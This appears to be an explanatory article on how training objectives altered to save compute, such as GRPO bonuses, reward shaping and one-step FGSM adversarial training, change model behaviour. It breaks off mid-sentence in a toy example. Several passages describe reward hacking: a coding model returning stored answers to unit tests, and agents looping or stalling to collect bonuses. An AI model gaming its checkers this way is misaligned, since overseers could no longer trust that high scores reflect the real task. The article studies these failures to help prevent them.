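# Training objectives altered to save time or compute, and what the alterations do to model behaviour

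## Why training objectives get changed, and how to tell whether behaviour changed with them

A training objective is the quantity that a machine-learning system is trained to increase or decrease. Most AI systems today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A modern generative model has between a billion and a trillion parameters (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026, *Controllable AI*). Developers choose an objective and supply data or tasks, and an algorithm finds parameters that score well on that objective.

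Developers often train on a different objective from the one they would use if time and hardware were unlimited. They add a bonus so that learning starts sooner, have the model copy another model, or replace an exact calculation with an approximation. The objective they would have used is the reference objective, and the one that replaces it is the edited objective. The replacement can save a lot of time or compute, but it also changes what the algorithm optimizes. As a result, the finished model sometimes behaves in ways that the reference objective would not have produced, though often it does not.

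### How an objective shapes a model

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, a score where lower is better, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6.

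Gradient descent then lowers the loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope tells how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The algorithm moves every parameter a small step against its slope:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. If one parameter has a slope of +2 and the step size is 0.01, that parameter drops by 0.02. The algorithm updates all the parameters at once, then draws a fresh batch of data and repeats. The slopes come only from the loss, so a term that a developer added as a temporary aid moves the parameters just as a term for the real task does. If the loss doesn't include a quality, training can affect that quality only indirectly.

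After pretraining, developers usually train the model with the same kind of loss on curated examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of imitating correct text, and a reward function gives each attempt a numerical score. This reward may come from an automatic checker, human preferences, or a second model trained to grade. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. The model being trained is called the policy, the rule that chooses the next word or action, and one complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

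A raw reward is hard to use by itself, because 0.6 might be excellent on one problem and poor on another. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), handles this by training a second network, the critic, to estimate what reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without the critic. It generates several rollouts for the same prompt and scores each against the rest of its group:

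$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, as *FIPO* (2026) points out, so a muddled step in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

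Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a mathematics problem. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In some versions of the exercise, the developer gives 0.1 to a wrong answer that is in the requested format.

| Rewards of the four rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
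| 1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.275 | 0.421 | +1.72, −0.42, −0.65, −0.65 |
| 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.025 | 0.0433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

When all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the computer time spent on them produces no learning from the reward, which is why developers add a bonus. But dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. As the top and bottom rows show, a tenth of a point for formatting therefore changes the policy as much as a full point for a correct answer, provided that no attempt in the group is correct. If one attempt succeeds, the bonus has little effect. The bonus therefore has the most influence on problems the policy cannot yet solve, which are the ones developers add it for.

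GRPO's usual formula also includes a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen earlier copy of the model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If the current policy gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and the frozen copy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. If the two distributions are swapped, it is 0.37. The divergence is zero only when the distributions agree. The direction matters, which is easy to forget because people call the divergence a distance.

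Reward hacking means getting a high training reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure. For example, a coding model may be rewarded for passing unit tests, which are small programs that run its code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. The model can pass every test without solving the problem by writing code that recognizes those inputs and returns stored answers. In an older and simpler case, a simulated bicycle collected its bonus for progress by riding in circles. Neither case requires planning. An attempt of this kind happens to score well, so its advantage is positive and the update makes similar attempts more likely. Any reward that a developer adds can be hacked in the same way.

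### What an edit saves

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish their training costs in detail. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the institute's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 of those days, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took the rest. The team then ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips to get a better version.

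Generating rollouts usually takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. The Olmo team used roughly five times as much compute to generate rollouts as to train on them for the 32-billion-parameter model, and about fourteen times as much for the 7-billion one. Gholipour and colleagues measured a smaller share, 49% of training-step time on ordinary workloads and 58% on long reasoning, but they cite other measurements from about 70% to over 90%. Differences in response length explain much of the spread. Reinforcement learning can also take most of a small project's compute. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a Cantonese language model, the main reinforcement-learning stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training combined.

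Chip-hours are only one of the things an edit can save. Waiting is another. If the software must hold a whole batch until its slowest member finishes, one rambling attempt leaves the other chips idle. Olmo's rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens with a ceiling of 32,000, and Ettinger and colleagues calculate that simple batching would have wasted up to 54% of the generating compute. Communication costs time too, because the trainer has to send its new parameters to the machines that generate. In the first reinforcement stage of the smaller Cantonese model, that transfer and the restarting of the generating software took 15% of the time. Then there is memory, which is much of GRPO's appeal, since a critic can be about as large as the policy itself. (GRPO pays for this elsewhere. *RePO* (2025) names the need for several fresh rollouts per prompt as a notable limitation.)

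The last saving is in human labour. An automatic checker is faster and cheaper than paying people to grade answers or write out model solutions. In that same first stage, the Cantonese project spent 0.003 hours, about eleven seconds, computing rewards over 150 training steps.

These pressures are stronger at the largest developers. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that figure covers more than training. The run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute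 spending*, put it at about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A cheaper objective can therefore save many times what it cost to develop before the final run begins.

### Five kinds of edit

Developers can change an objective in five places.

- They can add a reward. The policy then maximizes the task reward plus something else: points for apparent progress (a shaping reward), points for each sound step of reasoning, or a deduction for length.
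- They can add a loss. The formula becomes $L + \lambda L_{aux}$, where the auxiliary loss $L_{aux}$ serves some purpose other than the task, such as keeping all the chips equally busy, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.
- They can substitute the target, so that the model learns to match something other than the original data. Distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's outputs, is the common case.
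- They can change the order of the tasks or rewards, usually from easy to hard. Such a planned order is a curriculum. The final task may be the very same one, but each update starts from wherever the last one stopped, so the route can affect the destination.
- They can approximate a calculation. The objective on paper stays as it was and the computer works out a cheaper estimate of it, for instance by training on rollouts from a slightly outdated copy of the policy.

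These categories overlap slightly. *MedLoc-R1* (2026), a method for teaching models to locate things in medical images, adjusts its reward to the model's performance during training, so it falls under both changed reward and changed order. GRPO is an approximation if we take PPO's critic as the reference.

The sorting is still useful because it suggests where to look for problems. An added reward can lead to rollouts that collect the extra points and neglect the task. When a teacher's outputs replace the original target, the model can also pick up whatever else those outputs contain. With an approximation, the main issue is whether its errors cancel. Random errors mostly average out over thousands of updates, though they slow learning. Errors that consistently push in the same direction act like an unintended extra term in the objective.

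### No objective is the true one

Both the reference objective and the edited one are stand-ins for what developers want. Developers want a knowledgeable and useful model, but next-word prediction trains it to continue documents, which include common mistakes that a good predictor should reproduce. Similarly, unit tests stand in for correct software but check only a finite list of inputs, and a grader's approval stands in for a good answer.

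A better score on the training objective does not guarantee a better model. Ettinger and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on single domains, such as mathematics or instruction following, with training on a mixture of domains. The single-domain runs earned higher training rewards in their own domains, but the mixed run did as well or better on separate tests later. They suspect that mixing domains prevented some reward hacking.

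The "reference" objective is therefore the one that takes more time or compute, not necessarily the right one, so an edit can improve a model. A fault that appears under both objectives is also no evidence against the edit. If a coding model cheats on its unit tests equally often with and without an added bonus, it makes sense to examine the tests.

### What counts as evidence

The best evidence is a matched control, a second training run that differs only in using the reference objective. Because the starting parameters, data, model size and settings are the same, any difference in behaviour beyond ordinary run-to-run variation must come from the change in objective.

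One experiment in the Olmo project comes close to this design, although its purpose was not to save time. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint on the same responses from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B. One copy learned to imitate the responses, and the other learned to prefer them to responses from a much weaker model. The checkpoint's average score over ten benchmarks was 70.3 before this training, 64.5 after imitation and 72.9 after preference training. The comparison is imperfect because the second copy also saw the weaker model's responses.

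When one objective learns faster than another, it is harder to decide what to hold equal in a comparison. After an equal number of steps, one model may be nearly finished while the other is half-trained. After an equal number of hours, the method that needs less compute per step has taken more steps. Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the time or compute needed to first reach a set level of quality, so a faster method that never reaches that level has saved nothing. Comparing behaviour at equal quality also seems the fairest choice for most purposes, though it can miss a problem that appears only late in a long run. Repeated runs matter too, because two runs with identical settings but different random numbers will not give identical models. Many published comparisons, including some of Olmo's, use only one run per condition.

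Matched controls are scarce because running one means doing the training that the edit was meant to avoid. Ettinger and colleagues write that reinforcement-learning experiments took too much time and compute for them to test every choice separately. They settled the data mixture on the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the larger one. Much of the good evidence about edited objectives likewise comes from small models, and applying it to large ones means extrapolating.

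Comparisons between separately built systems are weaker evidence. Olmo 3.1 Think scores 68.1 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, while Qwen 3 scores 37.3. Both have 32 billion parameters, but they differ in data, training stages and settings, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one objective. Many such comparisons with the same result would provide some evidence. An anecdote, such as a single odd transcript or training run, is weaker still. It can establish that a behaviour is possible, and sometimes it clearly reveals the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs or what would have happened under the slower objective.

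### Three ways a model can come out different

Changing the training objective may simply lower performance. For example, the Olmo copy that imitated Qwen's responses got worse on all ten benchmarks, and those scores showed no sign of anything beyond lost skill.

It may instead change the mix of abilities. The copy with preference training gained 7.5 points on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, but lost 4.5 on IFEval, another test of instruction following. Its average score rose, so the average alone would not have revealed the loss. Gains in instruction following can also come with losses elsewhere. When the team applied reinforcement learning to IFEval alone, higher IFEval scores came with lower scores on AlpacaEval, which grades general chat. Training on the mixture avoided this trade-off.

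The remaining possibility is an introduced behaviour, which the model shows under the edited objective but the matched control does not show, or shows much less often. Returning stored answers to unit tests would qualify if the control did not do it. Benchmarks are poor at detecting introduced behaviours because they count right answers, and a model that has learned to exploit a checker may well score higher on a benchmark that uses a similar one. The Olmo team repeated its 7-billion-parameter reinforcement-learning run on faster software, which cut the time from about 15 days to 6, and got similar performance. That is good evidence that the speed-up did little harm to the model's abilities, but almost no evidence about introduced behaviours, because finding those requires a separate search of both the model and the control.

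The control also needs enough rollouts. If a behaviour turns up in 3% of rollouts under the edited objective and in none of 20 control rollouts, that is almost no evidence of a difference, since a model with the same 3% rate would produce 20 rollouts without the behaviour more than half the time. If it is absent from 300 control rollouts, a true rate above about 1% is unlikely.

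## Bonuses for progress in reinforcement learning

A reward that arrives only at the goal is easy to specify but slow to learn from. Suppose a robot must choose left or right 20 times in a row, and only one sequence of choices reaches the goal. A policy that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. The rest score zero and give the algorithm nothing to learn from, as in the GRPO group whose four attempts all failed. When a task has many routes to the goal, successful attempts are also hard to learn from, because the reward comes at the end and doesn't show which earlier choices helped.

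To save training time, developers add a shaping reward, such as a point for each step closer to the goal. The reference objective rewards only reaching the goal.

A good bonus speeds up learning by shortening the task's reward horizon. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) defines this as, roughly, the number of decisions an agent (a policy acting in some environment) has to make before it gets accurate feedback on the first one. The paper analyses a simple algorithm that tries every plan within the horizon. The algorithm's learning time grows exponentially with the horizon but does not depend on how many situations the environment contains. With two possible actions at each step and predictable results, a horizon of 5 means 32 plans to compare, and a horizon of 30 means more than a billion.

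Laud and DeJong also tried a more ordinary learning algorithm on a simulated two-legged walker, which had about 30 actions per rollout to walk as far as it could. They kept the bonus the same but varied how long the walker waited for it. With a bonus after every action, the average distance first reached 11 metres after 1,400 rollouts. It took 2,700 rollouts with a bonus every five actions, 4,500 with one every fifteen, and 7,000 with none. The bonus therefore reduced the number of rollouts by up to a factor of five, but it was the best one from their earlier work on walking, so a first guess at a bonus would probably help less. They reported distance but not gait, so it is unclear whether the walkers that learned faster also walked differently.

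### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, learning to balance and steer at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning the bonus whenever it headed towards the goal and receiving no penalty on the rest of each lap. Randløv and Alstrøm acknowledged that their reward function had rewarded this behaviour.

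Simple arithmetic shows how it happens. Put an agent three steps from a goal worth 10 and pay it 1 for each step nearer, with no charge for stepping away. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, walking straight to the goal is worth

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 \times (1 + 10) = 12.77$$

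Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 on every other step:

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} = 50.25$$

A policy that maximizes this reward never reaches the goal. At $\gamma = 0.9$, distant rewards count for much less, so the loop is worth 5.26 and the goal 10.81, and the same bonus does no harm. The two routes are worth the same at a discount factor of about 0.958. Developers most want a bonus for tasks with distant goals, but those tasks need a discount factor close to 1, because otherwise the goal's reward is discounted to almost nothing at the start.

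Penalising each step does not necessarily help either. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives an example in which the agent loses 1 point per step, gains 3 for each move in the right direction, and gains 100 for reaching the goal. A step forward followed by a step back still yields a net gain of 1. Without discounting, repeating this enough times yields more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

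### A bonus that cancels out

The obvious fix is to make the penalty for a step away from the goal equal to the bonus for a step towards it. The designer assigns each state $s$ (each situation the agent can be in) a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a step towards the goal adds 1 to the reward and a step away subtracts 1.

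This almost works. Stepping forward and back forever is now worth only $1 - 0.99 + 0.99^2 - \dots = 0.50$. But the total bonus still depends on the route, because each repayment comes a step after the gain and discounting makes it slightly smaller. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this by discounting the new potential as well:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

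To see the effect, write out the discounted total over a rollout that passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The opening bracket contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the next one contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. Every later potential cancels in the same way until only the two ends of the sum remain. Mathematicians call this telescoping:

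$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In the example, $\Phi(s_0)$ is −3. The final potential is 0 if the agent reaches the goal, and $\gamma^T$ shrinks to 0 if it wanders forever. The bonus therefore adds exactly 3 in both cases, so the returns differ only in the goal reward.

The bonuses for individual steps confirm this. The three steps to the goal earn 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, which add up to 3 after discounting. Stepping forward and back forever alternately earns 1.02 and loses 0.97, and the discounted total is again 3. Standing still at the start forever earns 0.03 a step, which also adds up to 3 after discounting.

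| Route, at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Goal reward | Plain bonus | Total with plain bonus | Potential-based bonus | Total with potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9.80 | 2.97 | 12.77 | 3 | 12.80 |
| Forward and back forever | 0 | 50.25 | 50.25 | 3 | 3 |
| Standing still forever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Steps in a loop can earn a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its discounted total by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that summarizing the result as "a loop earns no bonus", as people sometimes do, is too strong.

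Ng and colleagues' theorem also covers tasks in which chance plays a part. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest discounted total that any policy can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It equals the immediate reward $R$ plus the discounted best total from the next state, averaged over the possible next states (the average is written $\mathbb{E}$):

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

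This is the Bellman equation. Now subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \left(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\right)\right]$$

The result is the Bellman equation for a task whose reward is $R + F$, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. The equation has only one solution, so $Q^* - \Phi$ is the best attainable total with the bonus included. The bonus changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

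If a designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves or where its rewards are, only bonuses of this form are certain to preserve the best policies (apart from trivial changes such as rescaling the whole reward). Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task, as the plain bonus was at a discount of 0.9.

### Conditions, and agents that stop early

The bonus must use the same discount as the task. If rollouts can last forever, the potential must be bounded, or the leftover term might not vanish. Without discounting, every policy must eventually reach a final state. All final states, including bad ones, need a potential of zero. If a dead end had a potential of 5, an agent that finished there would keep part of that 5, and its total bonus would again depend on its route.

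However, the potential does not have to be accurate or even fixed. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on an extension of the theorem to potentials that change over time, so the potential can keep improving during training without changing which policies are best.

The zero rule for final states can give the agent a large bonus for failing. Suppose the example has a pit beside the starting point, and falling in ends the rollout. The potential jumps from −3 to 0, so the step into the pit earns a bonus of 3, compared with 1.02 for a step towards the goal. Both routes still earn 3 in total, but partway through training the agent may have seen only that the step into the pit earns about three times as much. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes the same problem in a navigation task with lava. At one position,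 stepping into the lava earns an immediate bonus of 0.5, while the best step forward earns at most 0.12.

The theorem is about the best policies, and practical training runs usually stop before finding one. The theorem holds even for a bad potential, which can slow learning arbitrarily and direct exploration away from the useful parts of the environment, as *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out.

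Many algorithms keep running estimates of $Q^*$, called Q-values, and update them after each step. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as an agent with no bonus whose initial Q-values are higher by $\Phi$. Enough experience will therefore correct a bad bonus, just as it corrects bad initial Q-values, but if training stops early, part of the bonus's influence can remain in the agent's behaviour.

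In GRPO, a potential-based bonus may have no effect. All the rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so without discounting the bonus adds the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to each rollout's total reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Such a bonus can help only an algorithm that credits steps separately, as methods that reward individual reasoning steps do.

### How practitioners choose their bonuses

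The safe form of bonus has been available since 1999, yet most designers seem to rely on intuition. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

The team then studied the consequences in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The designer sets a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The reference objective gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. A designer short of time might add a reward for drinking,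 since the agent has to drink before it can eat.

Booth and colleagues first tested 5,196 such reward functions by training ten agents on each under several settings. A reward function that worked well with one setting often worked badly with another. When they changed the discount from 0.99 to 0.8, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.07, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. In 1,000 further runs per setting, one reward function gave average scores of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 at a discount of 0.99 and 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8. They also compared 107 reward functions across four learning algorithms. For two of the algorithms, PPO and the related A2C, the best of the 107 was the unshaped reference reward.

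Next they watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings by hand. Seventeen were PhD students, and most of the others were master's students or advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour, and anyone whose agent finished in the top ten won $10. Although all the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward, 97% of the participants added a bonus.

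To check the submitted rewards, the team computed the best policy under each and compared its score with that of the best policy under the plain reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submissions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so 53% of the participants had written a reward whose best policy failed in at least one layout. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and a penalty of 1 for being both. The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, much as the bicycle rode in circles, because drinking earns a steady reward and walking to the food risks the penalty.

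Most of these mistakes came from ranking the four states by how good each seemed and assigning rewards to match, as 83% of participants did in their comments. The algorithm maximizes the sum of rewards over time, so a mediocre state that the agent can occupy indefinitely may be worth more than a good one that is hard to reach. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate.

Trial and error also led some participants to overfit their reward functions to their own set-ups. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

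This is good evidence that bonuses can change which behaviour is best, because the check varied only the reward and the participant's chosen discount. But it covers one toy task, and most of the designers were students. The 53% is the share of reward functions with a faulty optimum, not the rate at which trained agents misbehaved, and an agent that stops learning early may never find the fault.

Some developers now have language models write the bonuses, and the same problem applies. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards are not potential-based, so they are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Bonuses that repeat at every step cause the most trouble because an agent can collect more reward by delaying the end of the task. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate like this, but it can still change which route scores highest.

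### How potential-based bonuses perform in practice

The most informative comparison of plain bonuses with potentials comes from robotics, where most successful systems have used plain bonuses. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to run under three reward schemes, ten times each. The baseline scheme rewarded the humanoid for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, and penalised effort, falls and similar faults. The second added plain bonuses for staying upright, keeping the body 0.60 metres high and holding the legs symmetrically. The third added the same three terms as potentials instead.

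All three schemes reached similar performance within 1,000 policy updates, and the potential-based one was only marginally faster. Earlier studies, mostly on grids and other simple systems, had reported much larger speedups. Final results varied less with the potential-based scheme, which had a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for plain bonuses and 2.025 for the baseline.

The clearest differences were in how the robot ran. Under the baseline objective, it ran with its legs turned inward, probably because that made early falls less likely, and it often fell when turning at speed. Both kinds of bonus corrected these problems. As a side effect, the plain bonuses also held the robot's average height at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, which the researchers had simply picked by hand. With the potential-based bonuses, its average height was 0.639 metres.

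Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each bonus from a tenth of its normal value to ten times it. With large weights, the plain bonuses made the robot better at what they rewarded but worse at running. The bonus for staying upright hurt running most, since a running body leans and sways. The potential-based bonuses were far less sensitive to the weight, which the team considers their main advantage. A developer can guess the weight badly and still get a usable robot, which may save more time than faster learning would.

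The team departed from the theorem in one respect, leaving the discount out of the bonus while keeping it in the rest of training. The exact formula had made learning unstable, but without it the strict guarantee no longer holds.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the exact formula can cause trouble, partly because it sometimes gives a bonus the wrong sign. In the running example, if the start is moved to 150 steps from the goal, a step nearer earns 2.49, but a step away still earns 0.51. With positive potentials, a small improvement can instead bring a penalty. The totals come out right in the end, but an algorithm early in training tends to repeat whatever has looked good so far. Müller and Kudenko show that every continuous potential has this fault for small enough changes.

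The initial Q-values also matter. In theory, the ideal potential for a state is the total reward that the best policy would collect from there, but a developer who already knew this would have little need to train an agent. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent this ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid, so the best action in each state had a shaped reward of zero and every other action had a negative one. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at zero, but failed to learn the task in 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. If the estimates start too high, even the best action turns out worse than estimated, and the agent keeps trying the others. If they start too low, the first mediocre action it tries turns out better than estimated and so looks better than the untried ones.

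The proposed remedy is to add a constant, chosen to fit the initial Q-values and the task's ordinary reward, to the potential of every non-final state. On a grid where only the goal gave a reward, the right constant led to fast learning, while the wrong ones brought no improvement in 250,000 steps.

The remedy caused a new problem on a version of the grid where every step gave a reward of −1. With a discount of 0.95 and initial Q-values of zero, the required constant is −20. Final states must keep a potential of zero, so any step that ends a rollout earns an extra 20, even if the rollout ends only because it hit the 250-step limit. Some runs found the goal very quickly, but others got stuck returning to a place where time had once run out. Although the bonus did not change which policy was best, these agents had not learned that policy when training ended. Müller and Kudenko say more training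 would eventually have freed them.

Müller and Kudenko also trained neural-network agents on two standard control tasks, ten times per setting, and the stuck runs did not recur. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, constants of zero or above made learning faster than without a bonus, and negative ones ruined it. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The potential was the car's speed, an imperfect guide because the car must slow down whenever it changes direction. Each step gives a reward of −1, and with a discount of 0.99 the constant that offsets this is −100. Only the agents with a constant of 0 or −100 learned to solve the task reliably, and those with −100 did best.

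## One-step attacks in adversarial training

Approximating an objective, rather than adding a bonus to it, is well documented in adversarial training because researchers have repeatedly trained the same networks with both the slow calculation and a fast one.

An image classifier that is very accurate on ordinary photographs can still fail when someone deliberately changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a sign to go straight ahead. Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by training it on altered images instead of the originals.

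### Searching for the worst small change

The reference objective looks for parameters that do well even on the worst change an attacker could make to each image:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the classifier and $\ell$ the loss. The change $\delta$ can move each colour value in the image by at most $\epsilon$. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise that loss.

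Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with $\epsilon = 8/255$. Each image has 3,072 colour values from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each by up to 8.

Nobody can try every such change, so attacks follow the gradient. This time the slopes show how the loss responds to each colour value, not to each parameter. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes a single full-sized step:

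$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y))$$

The one-step attack raises a colour value by 8 if the slope of the loss with respect to that value is positive, and lowers it by 8 if the slope is negative. If the loss were a linear function of the colour values, this would be the worst allowed change, because each value would raise the loss most at one of its limits. But a real network's loss is not linear, and the slope at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss a few units away.

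Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and works out the slopes again after each one:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon, \epsilon]}\left(\delta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta), y))\right)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is often 2/255, and clipping moves any value past its limit back to that limit. Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) uses gradient ascent on the loss. It isn't certain to find the worst change either, though more steps and more starting points get it closer.

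Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch, to update the parameters. FGSM adds one more for the attack and seven-step PGD adds seven, for totals of two and eight. *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports 25 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training images) with FGSM and 105 seconds with seven-step PGD, a ratio of 4.2, close to the 4 expected from the gradient counts.

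### How robustness collapses

FGSM training often goes well for several epochs and then fails abruptly. Accuracy jumps under the one-step attack but falls under the multi-step attack, sometimes to zero. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. The network has overfitted to the attack, and the failure appears on both training and test images.

In one of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's runs, catastrophic overfitting happened around epoch 13. They went back to epoch 12, resumed training and tested the network batch by batch, with 196 batches to an epoch. The network stayed robust for the first 140 batches. Over the next 250 or so, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped to zero while accuracy under FGSM rose. PGD accuracy was still zero when they stopped testing two epochs later.

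*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a similar run. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A developer watching only the usual training statistics would have thought the run was improving. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a network trained with a larger limit of 16/255 that scored 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD.

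Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested the network with partial FGSM steps before and after the collapse. Before it, longer steps caused more errors. Afterwards, the most damaging step was about 20% of the full length, and accuracy recovered as the step grew beyond that. Training had changed the loss surface so that the loss peaked close to the original image and was low again where the full step landed.

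A toy example shows why a single step then misses the worst case. Suppose that after $t$ units of change in FGSM's direction, the loss on an image is

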